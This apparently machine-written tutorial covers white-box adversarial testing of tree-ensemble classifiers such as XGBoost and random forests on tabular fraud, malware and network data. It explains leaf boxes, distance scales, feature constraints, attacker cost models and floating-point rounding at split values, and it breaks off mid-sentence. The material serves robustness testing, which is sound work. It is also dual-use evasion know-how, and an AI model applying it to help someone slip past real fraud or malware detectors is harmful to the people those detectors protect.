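# Testing the adversarial robustness of tree-ensemble classifiers with white-box attacks that respect feature types and ranges

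## How tree ensembles decide, and what it means to evade them

A tree ensemble classifies an input by adding up the outputs of many decision trees and comparing the sum with a threshold. The two common kinds are gradient-boosted trees and random forests. Both are used mostly on tabular data, which has named columns such as an amount, an age or a count of failed logins. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* that practitioners routinely use these models, especially in finance, because they make tabular data easy to model.

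In some of those uses, an adversary such as a fraudster or malware author can alter an input before it reaches the model, and a small alteration is sometimes enough to change the decision. Testing for adversarial robustness means searching for such alterations and measuring how large they have to be. The standard tools built for neural networks don't work on tree ensembles, because an ensemble's output changes only in jumps. However, anyone who can read the trees can find every place where a jump can occur.

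### From a split to a score

A decision tree is a nested set of yes/no questions. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed number, the split value, and sends the input left or right depending on the answer. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a single number. Libraries handle ties differently. According to the manual page *Decision Trees*, scikit-learn, a standard Python library, sends an input left when the feature is at most the split value. XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, sends it left only when the feature is strictly smaller.

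The score of an input $x$ is the sum of the leaf values it reaches in the $K$ trees, plus a constant called the base score:

$$s(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)$$

A boosted classifier usually turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is above one half exactly when the score is above 0. An operator who flags inputs only above a probability of 0.9 has moved the score threshold to $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and a tester has to attack the threshold in use. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked boosted models that predict ground movement after earthquakes, and warns that XGBoost stores the base score apart from the exported trees. A tester who reads only the trees therefore gets every score wrong by the same amount.

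Random forests fit the same formula. According to *Ensemble methods*, scikit-learn's forest averages the class probabilities of its trees, whereas the original random forest let each tree cast one vote. If tree $k$ gives the flagged class a probability $p_k$, the average is above one half exactly when $\sum_k (p_k - \tfrac{1}{2})$ is above 0, so $p_k - \tfrac{1}{2}$ can serve as the leaf value. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* describes random forests and boosted trees as the same model, trained differently. Boosting adds one tree at a time to improve on the sum so far, while a forest grows its trees separately on random samples of the data. An attack that needs only split values and leaf values therefore works on both.

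A detector small enough to check by hand makes this concrete. It reads an amount $a$, which can be any number from 0 to 10, and a count $n$, which is a whole number from 0 to 10. Its base score is 0, and it flags an input when the score is above 0. It has three trees:

- Tree A gives +1 if $n$ is under 3.5, otherwise −1.
- Tree B gives −0.5 if $n$ is under 4.0, otherwise +1.5.
- Tree C gives −1.5 if $a$ is under 4.2 and $n$ is at least 6.5, otherwise +0.3.

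Suppose the detector should flag the input $a = 5$, $n = 3$. Tree A contributes +1 because $n$ is under 3.5, and tree B contributes −0.5 because $n$ is under 4.0. Tree C contributes +0.3 because $a$ is not under 4.2, so its condition fails whatever the value of $n$. The total score is 0.8, which the sigmoid would convert to a probability of about 0.69, and the detector flags the input.

### Leaf boxes

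The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with one interval per feature. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compute this box by starting with the whole input space at the root and updating it at each split on the path to the leaf. Going left lowers the upper end of the tested feature's interval to the split value, unless it is already lower. Going right raises the lower end in the same way. The other intervals don't change.

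Tree C needs two splits, here first on $a$ and then on $n$, so it has three leaves, two of them with the same value. The detector has these seven leaf boxes:

| Leaf | Amount $a$ | Count $n$ | Leaf value | Reached by $a = 5$, $n = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 to 10 | under 3.5 | +1 | yes |
| A2 | 0 to 10 | 3.5 or more | −1 | no |
| B1 | 0 to 10 | under 4.0 | −0.5 | yes |
| B2 | 0 to 10 | 4.0 or more | +1.5 | no |
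| C1 | under 4.2 | under 6.5 | +0.3 | no |
| C2 | under 4.2 | 6.5 or more | −1.5 | no |
| C3 | 4.2 or more | 0 to 10 | +0.3 | yes |

The input reaches leaves A1, B1 and C3. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) calls such a list, with one leaf per tree, a leaf tuple. Every input with this tuple lies in the overlap of the three leaves' boxes, which is itself a box where $a$ is at least 4.2 and $n$ is below 3.5. The ensemble adds the same three leaf values for every input in this box, so they all score 0.8.

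Not every combination of leaves is possible. A1 needs a count under 3.5 and B2 a count of at least 4.0, so no input reaches both. Of the 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conceivable tuples, seven have a non-empty box if $n$ may be any real number. Checking pairs of leaves is enough to find them, because Chen and colleagues prove that boxes which all overlap two by two also share a common region. (This is a special property of boxes. Three discs can overlap in pairs and have no point in common.)

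Larger models have far more combinations. A three-tree loan model in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 conceivable tuples. The main earthquake model that Kumar checked has 100 trees and 2,380 leaves over four features. Multiplying its leaf counts gives on the order of $10^{137}$ conceivable tuples, but nearly all of them are impossible. The trees contain 2,280 splits, which can cut the four axes into at most about $571^4$ cells, or roughly $10^{11}$. Each non-empty box contains at least one cell, so there are no more possible tuples than cells. With hundreds of features, this bound is too high to be useful.

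### Why the usual attacks have nothing to follow

The best-known attacks on neural networks follow a gradient. They compute how the model's loss (a measure of its error on the input) changes with each feature, and then move the input in the direction that makes the loss grow. The Fast Gradient Sign Method does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

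Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, point out that this method and its descendants assume full access to a differentiable model. A tester who owns the trees has full access, but the trees provide no useful gradient. The loss depends on the input only through the score $s$, so by the chain rule its gradient is $L'(s)\,\nabla_x s$. The score is constant inside each box, so $\nabla_x s$ is zero there. At a boundary between boxes with different scores, the score jumps and has no derivative, but boundaries take up no volume. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero almost everywhere.

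In the running example, changing $a$ from 5 to 5.01 or 4.99 leaves the score at 0.8, so the one-step attack returns the original input. The Basic Iterative Method repeats this step and also returns the original input. Projected Gradient Descent starts from a random nearby point and stays there, which is just guessing. Even crossing a split value may not change the score. Moving $a$ from 5 to 4 takes the input from leaf C3 to leaf C1, and both hold +0.3.

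This flatness does not protect a model from attack. It removes the clue to where the decision boundary lies but does not move the boundary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. They used a method that needs no gradient to attack boosted models of 200 trees, trained in the ordinary way on small images of digits and clothing, and fooled them with changes imperceptible to a person.

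### Evasions and what the attacker knows

An evasion, often called an adversarial example in the literature, is a changed input that the model classifies differently from the correctly classified original. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition and also requires the changed input to lie within a chosen distance of the original. Requiring the original to be classified correctly keeps the model's ordinary mistakes from being counted as evasions. In the running example, an evasion is any valid input with a score of 0 or below, where "valid" depends on the rules about what an attacker may change.

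This is a question about the neighborhood of one input. Naik and colleagues distinguish it from sensitivity, which is whether any two inputs in the input space differ only in certain chosen features but get different answers. Checking for sensitivity requires searching the whole space, and such pairs can exist elsewhere even when a model does well around every test input.

A white-box attack uses the model's split values and leaf values to search for evasions, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) deliberately put no limit on the attacker's information, because they want to measure the robustness of the model itself. That seems the right choice for a tester, although people often object, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on robust trees, that the white-box setting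 is unrealistic because few real attackers have a copy of the model. If a white-box search proves that no evasion exists within some distance, the proof covers every attacker bound by the same rules, however much they know, whereas a black-box search that finds no evasion doesn't prove that none exists.

### Distance to the nearest evasion

Judging whether a change is small requires a distance. Kantchelian and colleagues use four, which favor different kinds of change. The third column gives each distance for a move from $a = 5$, $n = 3$ to $a = 6$, $n = 1$, which leaves the detector's score at 0.8.

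| Distance | How to compute it | Example | Kind of change it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | few features, by any amount |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 3 | few features, by limited amounts |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | about 2.24 | small changes over more features |
| L∞ | largest single change | 2 | equally small changes over many features |

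L∞ is the usual choice in this literature, but it isn't useful for yes/no features because flipping one of them gives the same distance, 1, as flipping fifty. For these features, L1 and L2 depend only on the number of flips, which is what L0 counts. All but L0 also treat a one-unit change in an amount as equal to a one-unit change in a count, an assumption that somebody has to justify for each data set.

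With a distance $d$ chosen, the minimum evasion distance of an input $x$ is the solution of an optimization problem:

$$r^*(x) = \inf_{x' \in V} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \neq c(x)$$

Here $V$ is the set of valid inputs and $c$ is the class the model assigns. The formula uses an infimum rather than a minimum because some boxes exclude an edge. There is no largest number below 4.2, so an attacker lowering $a$ can get as close to the infimum as they like without reaching it.

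Leaf boxes make this a finite problem, at least when every feature can take any real value. In the distance from an input to a box, each feature contributes nothing if its value is inside the box's interval, and otherwise the gap to the nearer end. From $a = 5$, $n = 3$ to the box of leaf B2, the gaps are 0 in the amount and 1 in the count. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, the nearest evasion lies in the closest non-empty box whose leaf values add up to the other class. Checking every box is infeasible for a large model, and the problem is NP-complete in general, so practical searches either use a solver that can discard many boxes at once or accept an evasion that may not be the nearest.

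### Upper and lower bounds

Any evasion gives an upper bound on the minimum evasion distance. If an attack finds one at distance 2, the nearest is at distance 2 or less. A proof that no evasion exists within distance 1.5 gives a lower bound, so together the two results place the minimum between 1.5 and 2. An attack that fails to find an evasion gives no bound.

Both kinds of bound can come from asking whether an evasion exists within distance ε. Chen and colleagues note in their verification paper that a method that always answers correctly can find the minimum distance by binary search. Each "yes" lowers the upper bound and each "no" raises the lower one, so ten questions shrink the starting interval about a thousandfold. In practice, the searches that Cascioli and colleagues use return an evasion, a proof that none exists, or a timeout, which leaves the input undecided.

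Upper bounds can be very loose. Zhang and colleagues compared several attacks with the exact minimum under L∞ on a boosted digit classifier with 200 trees per class. The black-box attack HSJA needed changes about 8 times as large as the minimum, and SignOPT, also black-box, needed changes about 14 times as large. Treating SignOPT's result as the minimum would therefore have overstated the model's safety margin by a factor of about 14.

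The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and measured how far each of 100 correctly classified images had to move before its predicted class changed. The boosted trees and the random forest were among the most accurate models but the least robust under all four distance measures. A solver computed exact minimum distances for the trees, the linear models and an ensemble of linear classifiers. The distances for the neural network and a support vector machine came from the best evasions an attack could find, so those two models may be less robust than they appear. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the trees and the other exactly solved models, but that comparison comes from a single task with pixels as features.

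A mistake about which inputs are valid can also invalidate an upper bound while leaving a lower bound intact. Suppose a solver allows fractional values of $n$, which should be a whole number, and proves that no evasion exists within some distance. The proof still holds for whole counts, because removing inputs from $V$ cannot bring the nearest evasion closer. But an evasion found under the same mistake might have a count of 2.6, which no real record could contain, so it doesn't give an upper bound on the distance to the nearest valid evasion.

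## Deciding what the attacker may change

The tester has to define the set $V$ of valid inputs before running any attack, because the model doesn't store it, and the outcome can depend on that definition. In the running example, every valid evasion has an amount under 4.2 and a count of at least 7, because with whole-number counts the score is negative only in that region (−1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = −1). An attacker starting from $a = 5$, $n = 3$ therefore has to lower the amount by more than 0.8 and raise the count by at least 4. Each cell below adds one rule for an attacker who can otherwise choose any valid input.

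| Choice | A rule that leaves an evasion | A rule that removes them all |
|---|---|---|
| Control | both features can change | only the count can change |
| Limits | count at most 10 | count at most 6 |
| Direction | the count can only rise | the count can only fall |
| Cost | total budget of 6 | total budget of 5 |
| Relation | amount at least 0.5 × count | amount at least 0.6 × count |

In the cost row, each step of 1 in the count costs 1 and each cut of up to 1 in the amount costs 2, so the minimum cost of evasion is 4 + 2 = 6. If the amount is the total of $n$ payments, the relation in the last row could come from a minimum payment. With a minimum of 0.6, seven payments add up to at least 4.2, and tree C never outputs −1.5.

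### Four kinds of constraint

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses four kinds of constraint for tabular data. Immutability constraints specify which features an attacker cannot change. Boundary constraints set the lowest and highest value of a feature. Type constraints specify whether a feature is continuous, discrete or categorical. Feature relationship constraints require numerical relations between features to hold, such as a rate equalling a total divided by a duration.

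All four can be written in one small language. A rule either compares two expressions or lists the values a feature can take, and rules can be joined with "and" and "or". Expressions are built from features, constants, the input's original values and the four arithmetic operations. Because they can include original values, rules can also restrict the direction of a change. For example, $x'_j \geq x_j$ forbids lowering feature $j$. The number of relations varies a lot between data sets. The phishing data that Simonetto and colleagues use have 63 features and 14 linear relations, while their botnet data have 360.

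The attack was designed for neural classifiers. It follows the gradient of the loss minus a penalty for each broken rule, and a tree ensemble has no usable gradient. The rules don't refer to the model, so they carry over unchanged. The attack's repair step, which recalculates every feature that a rule defines by an equation, also carries over. For example, if a rule defines the rate as the total divided by the duration, and the attacker doubles the duration without changing the total, the repair step halves the rate. The new rate may lie on the other side of a split value in the tree ensemble, so the tester has to score the input again after each repair.

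### Control, direction and limits

Whether an attacker controls a feature depends on who produces its value. For financial models, *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists repayment amounts, transaction frequencies and self-reported income among the features an attacker can often manipulate, and date of birth and account age among those they cannot. For network traffic, Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, treated as controllable only what the attacker's own host sends and when it sends it, which excludes the victim's replies.

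Some tests skip this step and let the attack change every feature, as *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) did with botnet traffic. At the largest budget, the attack evaded an XGBoost model on 64.7% of inputs, compared with 26.1% for random noise of the same size. The gap shows that the search exploits the model's structure. But according to the paper, not every success corresponds to traffic somebody could send, so a test like this overstates, by an unknown amount, what a real attacker can do.

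The direction in which a feature may change should have a separate rule, because many features are easy to change in only one direction. A malware author can add unneeded libraries to a program more easily than remove the ones it uses. A count of past events, such as previous logins, can rise but not fall unless the attacker can delete records.

Limits can come from the training data or from domain knowledge. Zaro, for example, clips every changed value to the range seen in training, which needs no expert and keeps out absurd values. But a fraudster can make a larger transfer than any on record, and a single data-entry error can stretch the range tenfold. Domain limits, such as the length of a field, the maximum packet size or a card's spending limit, describe what the system will accept. They take more work to set but are better as hard limits. The training data are more useful for setting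 a soft penalty on values that would look suspicious.

When a limit is uncertain, the tester can run the search twice, using wide limits to prove that no evasion exists and narrow limits to find evasions. Either result then holds whichever limit is correct. If an input has an evasion only under the wide limits, its robustness depends on which limit is correct, and more computing won't settle that. The running example is such a case if the true maximum count might be either 6 or 10.

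### Relations between features

The most common relation comes from one-hot encoding, which turns a category into a group of yes/no columns with exactly one 1. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that treats an input as invalid if a column in such a group holds anything but 0 or 1, if two columns are 1, or if all are 0. The last rule can reject genuine records when the data set leaves out some categories, because a record in an omitted category has 0 in every column.

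Switching the category of a one-hot encoded feature always changes two columns, so an attack that changes one column at a time and checks validity after each step can never switch categories. The attack has to treat the whole group of columns as one feature and count a switch as one change.

Attack tools handle invalid examples differently. AURORA gives implausible examples less weight in its robustness score, but never zero weight. Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid example as a failed attack, which fits the definition of an evasion better. Partial weights also make the score hard to interpret.

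Summary statistics need more care. Zaro puts the minimum, mean and maximum of a quantity back in order after each change. That removes obvious nonsense, but correct order doesn't guarantee that the three values can occur together. Among $k$ packets, at least one has the minimum size and at least one the maximum, so

$$\frac{(k-1)\min + \max}{k} \;\leq\; \text{mean} \;\leq\; \frac{\min + (k-1)\max}{k}$$

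If four packets have a minimum size of 40 bytes and a maximum of 100, their mean size must lie between 55 and 85 bytes. A mean of 45 is therefore impossible, even though it passes the ordering check (minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum).

Other features depend on each other without an exact formula. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024), which attacks four tree-based models, contrasts these with body mass index, which can be calculated exactly from height and weight. For the looser dependencies, it uses regression models to predict the dependent feature from the features that influence it. This keeps the changed record plausible, but a prediction only estimates what is possible, so it works poorly as a hard constraint.

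### Mining relations from data

Writing relations by hand takes an expert who knows every column. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them from the training data instead. It looks for denial constraints, which are rules from database research that list conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of rows. In data about a bank's marketing calls, such a rule could forbid two customers from having the same number of earlier contacts but different outcomes of the last campaign. Across all pairs, this rule is only roughly true. It becomes exact if the second row is always a customer with no earlier contacts and the outcome "unknown". The rule then requires every customer with no earlier contacts to have an unknown outcome.

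The mining program, FastADC, keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the data break it, so that a few malformed records don't eliminate a useful rule. CaFA then ranks the rules, favoring short ones with wide support, and chooses the reference rows that fit each rule best. During an attack, CaFA first changes the input within the feature types and ranges. Then a logic solver, Z3, frees some of the features and searches for values that satisfy all the mined rules.

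Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the quality of the mined rules in two ways. Completeness is the share of genuine test rows that satisfy every rule. To measure soundness, they broke a relation known to hold in genuine rows and counted how often the rules detected the violation. On the bank data, 100 rules accepted 99.1% of genuine rows but detected only 7.1% of violations. About 3.5 million rules detected every violation but accepted only 14.4% of genuine rows. They chose 5,000 rules as a compromise, with 88.3% completeness and 75.1% soundness.

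That compromise rejects more than one genuine customer in nine. An attack that follows these rules will only miss some evasions. The problem is more serious for a proof, because an exact search under the same rules could find no evasion even when a possible customer record would be one. Mined rules are therefore safer as suggestions for an expert to confirm than as a definition of $V$.

CaFA was also designed for neural classifiers and leaves other models to future work. Someone testing a tree ensemble can reuse its mining, feature types and solver, but has to replace the gradient search. If the solver adjusts an input after the attack, it may push a feature back across a split value and undo the evasion. Checking the relations during the search avoids this.

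In *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) replace explicit rules with neural networks that learn which features influence which others. They argue that mining finds only a sparse set of high-confidence rules and misses most of the dependencies. When the attack changes one feature, their method shifts the dependent features by the difference in the networks' predictions. An increase in income, for instance, would carry over to the tax bracket. Their search also needs a differentiable classifier, although the shifting step doesn't. When a relation follows from a formula, calculating the value is still better than learning it.

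### Why one ε misleads

Raw feature units rarely work for the attacker's budget, ε. If ε is 1 for every feature, the attacker can flip any yes/no flag but can add only one byte to a million-byte transfer. Itzhakev and colleagues consider the L2 and L∞ norms meaningful only when all features are numeric and share a scale.

Rescaling features doesn't make one perturbation budget suit every feature type. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) divides each feature by its training range and calculates how much ε = 0.05 allows it to change. A byte count can change by several thousand bytes, while a flag can change by only 0.05. Since a flag must be either 0 or 1, an attacker with this budget can't change it at all.

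Four scales are in common use for numeric features. CaFA divides the change by the feature's range and allows one thirtieth of it. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) divides by the standard deviation, so that changes to features with a narrow spread count for more. Zaro takes the logarithm first and divides by the standard deviation of the logarithms, $\sigma$, so that a step of ε multiplies $1 + |x|$ by $e^{\varepsilon\sigma}$. The fourth scale is percentile rank, which *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) uses to price the changes that would win a rejected applicant a better decision. With $m$ reference values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ of the feature, the distance is

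$$d(x, x') = \big|\hat F(x') - \hat F(x)\big|, \qquad \hat F(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[x_i \leq t]$$

where $\hat F(t)$, the empirical distribution function, is the share of reference values that are at most $t$.

Take a feature with ten reference values, the sizes of ten transfers in euros: 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 80, 120, 250, 900 and 8,500. Their range is 8,490, their standard deviation about 2,513, and the standard deviation of $\ln(1+x)$ about 1.88. The system accepts transfers from 0 to 10,000 euros. With ε = 0.1, the four scales allow very different changes:

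| Scale | Size of the step | Allowed from 50 | Allowed from 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 849 euros | 0 to 899 | 51 to 1,749 |
| Standard deviation | 251 euros | 0 to 301 | 649 to 1,151 |
| Logarithm | factor of 1.21 on $1 + x$ | 41 to 61 | 746 to 1,086 |
| Percentile rank | one tenth of the sample | 40 to just under 120 | 250 to 10,000 |

On the range scale, a "10%" budget lets the attacker change an ordinary transfer of 50 euros to almost any amount that nine of the ten customers sent. The standard-deviation scale has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the one large transfer dominates the standard deviation. If a clerk had mistyped that transfer as 85,000, the upper limit for the 50-euro transfer would rise from 899 to 8,549 on the range scale and from 301 to about 2,595 on the standard-deviation scale. It would rise from 61 to 64 on the log scale and stay the same on the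 rank scale.

The log scale suits quantities for which effort depends on the proportional change, so that going from 50 to 60 is about as hard as going from 500 to 600. However, the same budget can still allow different proportional changes in different features. In Zaro's traffic data, ε = 0.2 lets the median feature grow by a factor of 1.9, but the factor ranges from 1.4 to 2.8 across the middle half of the features.

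Percentile rank doesn't depend on units and reflects how unusual a value is in the population. But it doesn't change when a value moves within a gap between reference values, as from 250 to 899 in the example. It also doesn't change beyond the largest reference value, where $\hat F$ stays at 1 and only a separate upper limit can stop the attacker. A larger sample shrinks the gaps but doesn't limit movement beyond the largest value. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* acknowledges a further assumption, that one percentile is equally hard to change in every feature, and suggests that an expert adjust it.

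None of these scales works well for flags. If 1% of records have a flag set, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so flipping it counts as a change of ten standard deviations. In percentile rank, the same flip counts as a change of 0.01. For flags and categories, it works better to allow or forbid each switch, or to count it as a fixed amount of change.

The trees can stay as they are whichever scale the tester picks. All four distances never decrease as a value moves away from the original, so a budget of ε per feature always gives one interval per feature in the model's own units. The attack needs only these intervals, which together form a box around the input.

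### Costs and total budgets

A scale measures the size of a change, which may have little to do with what the change costs the attacker. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, describes its perturbation budget of 0.1 on standardized features as a stress test and calls for budgets based on money and attacker costs.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, build such costs into the limits. (The first author is not the Chen of the verification paper.) They ask an expert to rate each feature twice, once for raising it and once for lowering it, as negligible, low, medium or high cost. The expert considers money, whether the attack still works afterwards, and how suspicious the change would look. Each rating corresponds to a width, and the attacker can move feature $j$ within

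$$C(x_j) = [\,x_j - l_j,\; x_j + h_j\,]$$

where $l_j$ and $h_j$ shrink as the cost rises. In one of their settings the widths are 12%, 6%, 3% and 0% of the feature's range. The limits can also depend on the input, for example by letting the attacker change only malicious examples.

One case study uses a detector for spam links on Twitter with 25 features and rates changes to them by their cost to the spammer. Lowering the average number of IP addresses behind a landing page has a low cost, while raising it has a high cost because the spammer must rent more "bulletproof" servers, which tolerate malicious content. Tweeting less has a negligible cost, but tweeting far more has a medium cost because it draws attention.

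Intervals alone allow the attacker to use every feature's full allowance at once. To measure total effort, Chen, Wang and colleagues minimize a weighted sum with separate weights for increases and decreases:

$$\sum_j \Big( w_j^{+}\max(0,\, x'_j - x_j) + w_j^{-}\max(0,\, x_j - x'_j) \Big)$$

They set the weights in inverse proportion to the widths, so 12%, 6%, 3% and 0% become weights of 1, 2, 4 and infinity. The choice of weights can change which model looks safer. Under the weights above, two of the models they trained to resist attack had average evasion costs of 0.099 (trained with cost-based limits) and 0.080 (trained with a uniform ε of 0.03). Under weights of 1, 2, 3 and 3, which allow high-cost changes, the order reversed, to 0.051 and 0.070.

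Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Treant*, describe the attacker by a list of rewriting rules and a total budget $K$. A rule has the form

$$[a, b] \xrightarrow{\,f\,}_{k} [\delta_l, \delta_u]$$

and means that if feature $f$ lies between $a$ and $b$, the attacker can pay $k$ and add any amount between $\delta_l$ and $\delta_u$. The attacker can apply rules repeatedly and in any order until the budget runs out. In their example, a feature has the value 9, the split value is 12, and a rule of cost 1 adds up to 3 while the feature is between 6 and 10. Adding 3 at once gives 12, which stays on the left side of the split, and the rule no longer applies there. Adding 1 first and then 3 gives 13 and crosses the split at a cost of 2. The greedy step fails where the patient one succeeds, so a search has to consider the ends of the rules' intervals as well as the split values.

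For a credit data set, Calzavara and colleagues let the attacker reduce a reported payment delay by one month if it is at most five months, lower a bill by 4,000 Taiwan dollars if it is between 20,000 and 500,000, or raise the amount of given credit by 20,000 if it is below 200,000. Each change uses 10 units of the attacker's budget, which they vary from 10 to 60. They present these rules as plausible test scenarios and leave the real ones to domain experts.

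Rewriting rules with a total budget $K$ can express some of the usual distance limits. If each rule uses one unit of the budget and allows any change to one feature, $K$ is an L0 limit. If each rule allows a small step and uses budget in proportion to the step's size, $K$ approximates an L1 limit. An L∞ limit needs a separate budget for each feature, because an attacker with a single total could spend it all on one feature. Limits per feature suit an attacker constrained by what each field will accept, while a total budget suits one constrained by money or time. Many attackers face both constraints, and the two kinds of limit can apply together.

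The cost function can also encode the rules on which direction a feature may move. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) sets the cost of an allowed move to the difference in percentile rank and the cost of a forbidden move to infinity.

### Changing features or changing the real object

Attackers send a payment, a program or a web page, and software calculates the features from it, so they can change the features only indirectly. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, show how this limits attacks on card-fraud models. One feature such models use is the number of transactions a card has made in the last 24 hours. An attack that edits features directly could raise this number from 5 to 12. A real attacker would have to change the times of several other transactions, which would also alter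 the counts and totals attached to those transactions.

Melo and colleagues therefore change only the raw fields and then update the features. If a card's total for the last hour is 1,200 and the fraudster cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. If the fraudster switches to another stolen card, the count goes back to 1. Costs are also easier to set for raw actions. After interviewing domain experts, they assigned a cost of 4 to faking a location, 26 to the largest change in amount and 49 to a complete switch of card, on a scale where doing everything has a cost of 100. The cost of changing an amount grows with the logarithm of the factor by which it changes. They call the exact values illustrative.

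Searching over raw actions instead of features gives evasions that are much closer to what a fraudster could do, but it requires access to the feature code and the surrounding transactions, and some feature updates are only approximate. The search is also harder because one raw action changes several features at once. Searching over features is still useful for proving robustness, provided the tester allows every combination of feature values that real actions could produce.

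The direct way to check an evasion found in feature space is to build the object it describes. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this with 11 phishing pages, editing each page's address and code by hand with the changed features as a guide. Their best attacks produced working pages that their neural detector missed in six cases, or about 55%. Using the mined relations worked no better here than changing as few features as possible. Those relations included coarse rules, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but not the subtler ones that link the proportions of different kinds of hyperlink.

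## Moving continuous and integer features across a split

Once the tester has defined the valid inputs, an attack picks a leaf box and moves each feature into the box's interval with the smallest possible change. The tester can calculate each new value separately unless a relation links the features. A continuous feature moves to the nearest edge of the interval, and a count moves to the nearest whole number inside it. Mistakes in this calculation can badly distort the result. In the running example, treating the count as continuous gives a distance of 0.5 instead of the correct 4.

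### The nearest edge and the guard step

Suppose the model sends a value left only when it is strictly below the split value. Every interval then has the form $[l, u)$, which includes its lower end but not its upper end. The nearest value to $x$ inside it is

$$x' = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } l \leq x < u \\ l & \text{if } x < l \\ u - g & \text{if } x \geq u \end{cases}$$

where $g$ is a small positive guard step. An attacker who raises the feature can stop exactly on $l$. An attacker who lowers it has to go slightly past $u$, because $u$ itself belongs to the next interval. If the model sends ties left, the intervals have the form $(l, u]$ and the guard step moves to the lower end: the attacker can stop exactly on $u$ from above but has to reach $l + g$ from below.

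Kantchelian and colleagues used a guard step of 0.0001, about the numerical tolerance of their solver. This works well for their features, which were pixel intensities between 0 and 1, but the same step can be too large or too small for other features. If two split values are only 0.00005 apart, a step of 0.0001 jumps over the interval between them. The step can also be lost to rounding when the split value is large and the library rounds the input.

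The rounding comes from single-precision numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits and so are spaced further apart as they get larger. The XGBoost source code defines split values in single precision, and according to JPMML, a project for running trained models in Java, the library also uses it for data and arithmetic. Between 4 and 8, neighboring single-precision numbers are about 0.0000005 apart. The closest one to 4.2 is about 4.1999998, so XGBoost would store that value for tree C. An amount of 4.1999997 is below the stored value, but XGBoost rounds it up to 4.1999998 before comparing, so the input goes right. An amount of 4.1999995 rounds down, so the input goes left. Above 2,048, single-precision numbers are so far apart that subtracting 0.0001 from a split value has no effect.

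A safer choice is the largest number below the split value that the library's own precision can represent, which most numerical packages can compute. Some features also have a smallest real-world step. If an amount is in euros and cents, the highest amount below 4.2 is 4.19.

### Why the real model has to check every evasion

Like XGBoost, scikit-learn rounds each input to single precision before comparing it with the split value, according to *Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX*. An attack program that reads exported trees and compares numbers in double precision can therefore take a different branch than the original model does.

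tidypredict's *Float precision at split boundaries* gives an example from Cubist, a rule-based regression model. (The tidypredict package rewrites models as R formulas or database queries.) The training data contained the value 6.226, but the model stored 6.2259998 as the split value. When the original model receives 6.226, it rounds the input to the same stored number and applies the "at most" rule. The rewritten version keeps 6.226 in double precision, finds it larger than 6.2259998, and applies the other rule.

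The precision of split values isn't always easy to establish. tidypredict lists those of LightGBM, another boosting library, as single precision, while *Lightgbm, double, discrepencies* describes them as double precision. A tester can determine which precision the installed version uses by scoring a few inputs on either side of a split value.

Testers should therefore run every evasion through the deployed model, including its preprocessing, before counting it. Zaro did this with the results of an exact search on two tree ensembles, verifying 55 evasions and leaving 49 network flows undecided because the solver either ran out of time or returned a solution that failed to evade the real model. The score should also clear the threshold by a small margin. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that results can differ slightly between runs because floating-point additions can happen in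 a different order, so a score that barely crosses the threshold may cross back.

Re-scoring catches false evasions but not false proofs, because a proof produces no input to score. For a proof, the tester should leave out the guard step, include both ends of every continuous interval, and widen each end by one rounding step. The search then covers every input the real model could send to a given leaf, plus a few it would send elsewhere.

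### Whole numbers and merged splits

For a count, the tester can replace every split value with a whole number. Write $\lceil \tau \rceil$ for the smallest whole number that is at least $\tau$. If a whole number $n$ is below $\tau$, it is also below $\lceil \tau \rceil$, so it is at most $\lceil \tau \rceil - 1$. Conversely, $\lceil \tau \rceil - 1$ must be below $\tau$, or it would be a smaller whole number that is at least $\tau$. With $\lfloor \tau \rfloor$ for the largest whole number that is at most $\tau$, the two conventions become

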